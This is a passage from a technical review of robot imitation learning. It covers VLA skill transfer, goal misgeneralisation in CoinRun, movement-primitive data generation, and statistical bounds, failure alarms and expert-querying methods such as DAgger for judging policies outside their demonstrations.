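In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested on a physical arm whether a policy can transfer a skill from one object to another. They demonstrated rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, then asked the robot to rotate the banana. π0.5 and a second VLA, OTTER, performed the demonstrated pairs almost perfectly but failed to transfer the skill. The researchers' own model, w²VLA, transferred it reliably. It receives the names of the skill and the object separately,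 and a frozen vision-language model turns the object's name into a map of where the object is. The researchers also hid part of the visual input half of the time during training, so that the policy could not tie a skill to the look of one object.

### A wrong aim or a memorised path?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

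Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

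Later work confirmed the effect and tried several remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and it went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. The standard agent never sought the coin but still got it in 59% of levels by running into it accidentally. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

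It is tempting to describe the robot that grasps at empty air in the same way, but the definition is stricter than that. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other treats it as a device d that simply executes a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)η(R), p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)η(d).

Here η is the probability of each reward or device before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its behaviour better on average than the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues also say that training has to be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of actions.

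LIBERO's demonstrations lack that diversity, and the LIBERO-Plus results offer a rough test of whether π0 learned a wrong aim or memorised a path. If it had learned to aim for the bottle's usual place, it should still succeed when the bottle is there and only the arm's starting pose changes. It succeeded only 6.6% of the time, which looks much more like a memorised path. The test is imperfect because a new pose also changes the camera image. UniVLA still succeeded 50% of the time under the same change.

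The policies in *ManipScope* come closer to goal misgeneralisation. They reached and grasped objects in new scenes, but often the wrong ones. On three training tasks, they first moved the object that is handled first in the demonstrations, whatever the instruction. However, they may have been repeating a habit rather than pursuing a goal, and the definition of goal misgeneralisation assumes a reward, which behaviour cloning does not use.

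The two failures need different data. Scattering the blocks over the table makes a memorised path useless. But if every demonstration moves the red block, a policy that always takes the red block fits the data as well as one that follows the instruction, however widely the blocks are scattered. To separate these rules, the demonstrations must pair the same scene with different instructions. The CoinRun result is weak evidence that a small share of such examples would be enough, since it comes from a video game rather than a robot arm.

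A DMP doesn't learn its goal, g, so it cannot misgeneralise it, but the program that supplies g and the program that picks the primitive can both misgeneralise.

### Movement primitives as teachers

DMPs can also generate training data for neural networks. In *DynaMimicGen*, Pomponi, Baraldo and colleagues (2025) start with one or two human demonstrations. They split each demonstration into subtasks, such as grasping a mug and placing it in a drawer, and fit a DMP to each subtask. In a new scene, the program applies the formula above to the gripper's final pose and uses the result as the DMP's goal. If someone moves the mug during the motion, the goal moves too. The researchers kept only the successful runs, 1,000 for each version of a task in simulation.

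On a simulated block-stacking task, a diffusion policy trained on the single human demonstration succeeded in 1% of trials, while one trained on the generated data succeeded in 83%. Data from an earlier generator, MimicGen, which used ten demonstrations, led to 74% success. When the objects were not moved while the DMPs were running, the success rate was only 45%, because the DMPs then produced training trajectories that had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in where they ended.

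Pomponi and colleagues generated 50 trajectories for each of three tasks on a physical Franka arm while a person moved the objects. They then trained a policy on each set by behaviour cloning.

| Task | DMP generator | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94% | 86% |
| Stack | 88% | 32% |
| Clean up | 96% | 26% |

Pomponi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the small amount of data. The generator also had an easier job, because it already had the order of the subtasks and the object each one applied to. They still see a reason to train a policy, since a policy can combine several ways of doing a task, while the generator uses one demonstration at a time.

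*DROM* uses DMPs in a similar way and adds language input. People demonstrated each of 17 skills one to four times, and DMPs expanded these demonstrations to 300 trajectories per skill. A diffusion model with about 60 million parameters learned from the trajectories to generate a whole motion of 64 poses for a named skill. For pouring, using four demonstrations instead of one raised the success rate from 22% to 92%, even though the total stayed at 300 trajectories. The extra demonstrations contained different ways to approach the cup, which a DMP cannot produce by moving its goal.

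Both systems use the original forcing term with the factor g − y₀, so their training data can include the over-amplified motions described earlier. If the cup rises to 0.85 m on its way to a coaster on a book but still arrives upright, a check based only on the result will accept the motion, and the network will learn the exaggerated lift.

*DROM* also chooses the skills. A small language model compares the request with example phrases for each skill. If exactly one skill matches, the robot performs it. Otherwise, a large language model writes a sequence of skills or rejects the request. Clearing up to three cubes into a drawer succeeded 60.9% of the time. The sequence was correct in 72.5% of cases, and the robot successfully carried out 84% of those correct sequences.

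Across 250 trials of five such tasks, the system made more errors in choosing actions than in carrying them out. The most common failure was a wrong sequence, at 16.8%, followed by failed grasps, at 4.4%. In a separate test, the system misclassified 10 of 50 requests that needed several skills as needing only one, and the large model failed to reject 14 of 100 requests beyond the robot's abilities.

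These figures leave out most vision errors, because *DROM* locates objects by printed markers attached to them. The diffusion model also cannot adjust a motion if an object moves after the motion has been generated, whereas a plain DMP adjusts when its goal changes. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change the scene only before the robot starts, so they do not test this ability, as *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) points out. That paper adds a test in which the object moves by up to 10 cm during the task.

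The network in *DROM* outputs poses directly, so the DMP's proof of convergence does not apply to it. Movement Primitive Diffusion, the source of the closed formula given earlier, avoids this problem by having the network predict the parameters of a primitive, which produces the motion.

### Explicit structure or broad data

The strongest evidence for explicit structure comes from the *DynaMimicGen* experiments, which compared two kinds of input using the same kind of generated data. On the harder version of the mug task, behaviour cloning succeeded in 59% of trials with camera images and 97% with exact object positions. The RageVLA results also support explicit structure, since making its action network about three times as large raised its LIBERO-PRO average only from 72% to 73%. In *ManipScope*, instruction following partly recovered when a language-model agent selected the target and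 a trained policy carried out the motion.

But the simulator supplied exact positions, whereas on a real table they have to be estimated. Someone also has to decide what to list, and a list of only objects and positions leaves out whether the cup is full or the coaster is wet. A network trained on enough varied scenes might pick up such facts from the images without anyone naming them. This is the main argument for broad data, and VLAct's results with new objects support it, as does Fei and colleagues' finding that models with more diverse training tended to be more robust.

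The two approaches depend on each other more than their advocates' comparisons suggest. As Singh and Kanjilal note, a policy does not need an explicit object position if the object never moves in training. Varied data help only if someone has thought to vary the right things, such as the instruction as well as the positions of the blocks.

A DMP does not meet the fifth condition, because its equations do not check whether g is the right place or whether the primitive is the right one. VLAs are meant to meet it, and the best now cope with moved objects in most trials, but the instruction still had little effect on which objects several of the policies tested in 2026 chose. The DMP's advantage is that the goal and the primitive are separate choices that a person can read before the arm moves. A screen can mark g on the camera image and show the primitive's name beside it, so a person who sees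 the mark on the saucer can stop the robot.

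## Testing and monitoring a policy outside its demonstrations

Most neural-network policies have no equivalent of the DMP's scaling law. An engineer who wants to rely on such a policy to carry a full cup can test it, add an alarm, or have it query the person who demonstrated the task. All three methods come with guarantees, but under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### What a hundred good trials prove

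Suppose the robot places the cup 100 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%, so the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

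The calculation holds however the policy works, provided that the trials are independent and future situations come from the same distribution. If the robot's behaviour hardly varies and the engineer tests ten arrangements of the table ten times each, there are in effect only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over all situations. A policy that fails every time the coaster lies on a book would still have a 61% chance of passing all 100 trials if the book appears in one situation out of 200.

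In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning to trials that include failures. Their bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes it slightly tighter than the standard one, though two people with the same data will get slightly different bounds. They tested a diffusion policy that had learned, with nothing else on the table, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with other objects present, none of them red, and in 4 of 50 with a second red object in view. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively.

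The researchers had guessed correctly which change would harm performance, but intuition was less useful in simulation. New colours greatly worsened the performance of the policies for moving a can and placing a square nut on a peg, but hardly affected those for lifting a cube and passing an object between two arms. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly in the new setting. They also warn that the bound does not hold if someone keeps running trials until the results look good, or if the light changes as the sun sets.

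Many robot experiments include too few trials to support the comparisons people draw from them. *Physical AI* calculates that it takes about 356 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% reliably. Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops such a test for graded scores, which could record how much coffee was spilled instead of only whether the cup arrived. In one case reported in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 18 graded trials established a difference that would have needed 80 pass-or-fail trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds many simulated trials to a few real ones, but it still assumes a fixed distribution of situations.

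### Guarantees from the training data

A policy's score on its own training situations is usually too optimistic, because training picked the policy that did well on them. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") calculates how much to allow for this. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training on N environments then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

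C(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √[(D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

C(P) is the expected failure rate in new environments, and C_train(P) is the rate in the training environments. D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved P from P₀. If P₀ gives 50 candidate policies equal probability, D is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is then at most 0.08, so a 5% failure rate in training guarantees a rate of at most 13% in new environments.

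Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of this formula for their reported guarantees.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Real drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000, simulated | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

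The drone flights agree with the guarantee but only weakly confirm it, since 18 successes in 20 flights establish, on their own, a success rate of at least about 72%. The flights also did not test vision, because the drone had no real obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) extends the same theory to policies learned from demonstrations.

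The theory can also allow for some change between training and use. A weaker bound holds if D(new‖old), the divergence of the new distribution of environments from the old one, is at most B. Majumdar and colleagues trained the simulated vehicle among mostly small obstacles and allowed for larger ones, with B = 0.0819. With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate fell from 93.0% to 80.3%, while the vehicle succeeded about 91.8% of the time among the larger obstacles. But using this bound requires knowing B. If the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability in the old one, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

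### Setting an alarm

Even a well-tested policy will sometimes fail, so it helps to detect a failure in time to stop the robot. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, an alarm that learns only from successes. Their best score uses a neural network that turns observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared size of this noise, which tends to be implausibly large for unfamiliar observations.

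Conformal prediction then gives the threshold above which the score sets off an alarm. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score in each of, say, 19 successful calibration runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the run has a one-in-20 chance of setting off the alarm. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies over time, because some stages of a task normally score higher than others. They use some of the calibration runs to compute the average score at each moment and the shape of a band around it, and the rest to set the band's width.

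A new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate the engineer chose. This probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an individual threshold can have a false-alarm rate above α. With 19 calibration runs, about one threshold in seven will have a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

The guarantee does not cover failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The probability that an alarm is correct is also not 1 − α, although *SAFE* (2025), which presents a detector for VLAs, describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. For example, if a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches 76% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of successes, it will give 38 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

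### How well the alarms work

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which score will perform best. An earlier detector, which checks whether successive action chunks agree, was also slow, usually raising its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

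The false-alarm guarantee no longer held when the scene changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning cloth with a green one. With thresholds from the familiar scenes, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every success. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms were somewhat reasonable. Recalibrating on successes from the new scene helped, but someone must first notice the change and collect those runs.

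A VLA is often given new tasks, so its failure detector should not treat every new task as a failure. *SAFE* trains a small network on the VLA's internal features to separate successful runs from failed ones across several tasks. It evaluates the detector by the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. In simulation, one version of *SAFE* averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on tasks left out of its training. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, three of them left out, no method exceeded 64% on the new tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of five sets of tests but exceeded it in the other three, because the thresholds were set on familiar tasks.

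Four papers address these weaknesses in different ways. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates its detector on deliberately altered scenes. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to identify the moment of failure, and calibrates on three tasks before testing on seven others. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's actions and the task, and reports a 9% improvement over other detectors in recognising failures early on new tasks. It also predicted failures in new picking tasks on a real robot.

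Identifying the type of failure is harder still. On a real robot, the detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) was correct 54 to 57% of the time in familiar conditions but only 13 to 22% of the time in unfamiliar ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

Some failures do not look unusual. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one monitor for erratic actions and another, based on a vision-language model, for steady actions that make no progress, and notes that some failures may fit neither category. A monitor for erratic actions would probably miss the failures in *ManipScope* where policies reached for the wrong block, since the objects were familiar and the movement could be smooth.

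### Does the variance of a primitive give a warning?

Probabilistic and kernelized movement primitives produce a variance along with each motion. *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that reflects how much the demonstrations varied from uncertainty that reflects a lack of data. Only the second should rise in new situations, so the variance may not reliably warn of a new situation unless it captures that kind of uncertainty.

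The variance of a probabilistic primitive fails this test. In the earlier example, the height of the peak had a standard deviation of 2 cm across the demonstrations and a correlation of 0.3 with the final height. After the method conditions on a new final height, the standard deviation of the peak is

2 cm × √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.9 cm,

whatever the new height is. Raising the coaster by 8 cm moved the expected peak by 48 cm, yet the stated uncertainty is the same as for a coaster that hasn't moved.

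A kernelized primitive does better. Up to a constant factor, its variance at a new input s\* is

k(s\*, s\*) − k\*(K + λΣ)⁻¹k\*ᵀ,

in the notation used earlier, with k(s\*, s\*) the similarity of the input to itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarities in k\* fade with distance, so the subtracted term vanishes and the variance rises. If there is a single demonstrated input with almost no noise, the variance reaches 63% of its maximum at a distance of one kernel width and 98% at two. Beyond that it barely changes, so it cannot distinguish a new situation from a much stranger one.

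The variance also depends only on the chosen inputs. If the input is time, moving the coaster does not raise the variance, because the demonstrations covered every moment of the motion. If the input is the position of a person's hands, as in the soldering task, the variance rises when the hands are somewhere new but not when the circuit board is hot.

*Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2019) makes the arm yield more easily when this variance is high. That limits the force of an unexpected contact, but it doesn't ensure that the arm keeps a cup upright.

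### Asking for corrections

The person who demonstrated the task can also supply the missing information. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the best-known method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out its steps:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations.
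2. Let the robot act, with the expert choosing each action with probability β and the learned policy choosing it otherwise.
3. Have the expert label every state the robot visited with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, usually with a smaller β.

With DAgger, if the learned policy tends to let the cup sink in front of the tray's edge, the robot will visit that position and the expert will label it "lift". In plain cloning, that position might never appear in the training data. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues do not apply to DAgger, because they assume that the learner cannot get more labels from the expert. In the original tests, DAgger learned to steer in a racing game from a human and to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program, and did better than earlier methods.

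A robot arm is harder to teach this way because the expert has to name the right command for a situation without carrying it out, and the robot has to act on a half-trained policy, which may break some cups. DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the task can restart from the same distribution of situations as often as necessary.

### Asking only when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their imitator learns during a single run that never restarts, and it decides for itself when to ask. It begins with a countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At every step it ranks the models by weight and takes seriously each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. (This α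 is unrelated to the false-alarm rate.)

The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. It acts with those probabilities and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "set the cup down" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator sets the cup down with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If one model gave setting the cup down a probability of 1 and the other gave waiting a probability of 1, the imitator would always ask.

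Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, |A| the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12).

The sum is finite even over an endless future, so questions become rare, though they may never stop entirely. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator always remains among the models taken seriously.

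The main result concerns bad events. If an event within the first t steps would have probability p with the demonstrator in charge, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is still in the set is at most

t²s / [ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3))]³, where R = t²s/(27p).

Adding α/w covers the case in which the true model drops out. The fraction approaches zero as p does, so the imitator is very unlikely to do something the demonstrator would never do.

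With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Even for a single step, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰ for the fraction to be less than 1. The theorem is therefore useful only for events the demonstrator makes impossible, not for rare ones. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible.

Cohen and colleagues' simulated example went much better than the bound suggests. An imitator with about half a million models learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agent's clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the actual choices, and no client left. However, the models included the true demonstrator, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues concede that this requirement is unrealistic in many settings. Setting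 α well also depends on estimating w, for which they can offer no general advice.

### When nobody thought of the change

Suppose the engineer tested the cup task with the coaster 20 to 40 cm beyond the edge, and it is now at 60 cm. The trial bound no longer applies, but the engineer can still use a DMP's equations to compute the whole path and prove that it ends at the coaster. If the cup sometimes slips in the gripper, the trial bound accounts for the slipping even if nobody understands it, but the DMP's proof leaves it out. The trial bound depends on a distribution of situations, and the DMP's proof applies to the robot only if the model of the controller and the arm is right.

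Suppose the coaster is wet and the cup slides off it, and nobody had considered water. The coaster was dry in every trial, so neither the simple bound nor PAC-Bayes covers this case. An alarm may sound if the wet surface looks unusual to the camera, but it may also sound for a harmless new tablecloth, and the conformal guarantee covers neither the wet coaster nor the tablecloth. The variance of a kernelized primitive stays the same unless wetness is one of its inputs.

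Cohen's imitator would ask for help if some plausible model of the demonstrator predicted a different action for wet coasters. But if every model in its set uses only the coaster's position, they will all predict the same action, and the imitator will put the cup down without asking. With DAgger, the robot would learn to dry the coaster or refuse it, but only after a wet one had turned up while the expert was labelling.

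The DMP's planned path also ends at the coaster when the coaster is wet, as proved. An engineer who has already checked the planned paths by calculation can use the trials to test grip, friction and spilling, but someone still has to think of wetting the coaster in some of them.
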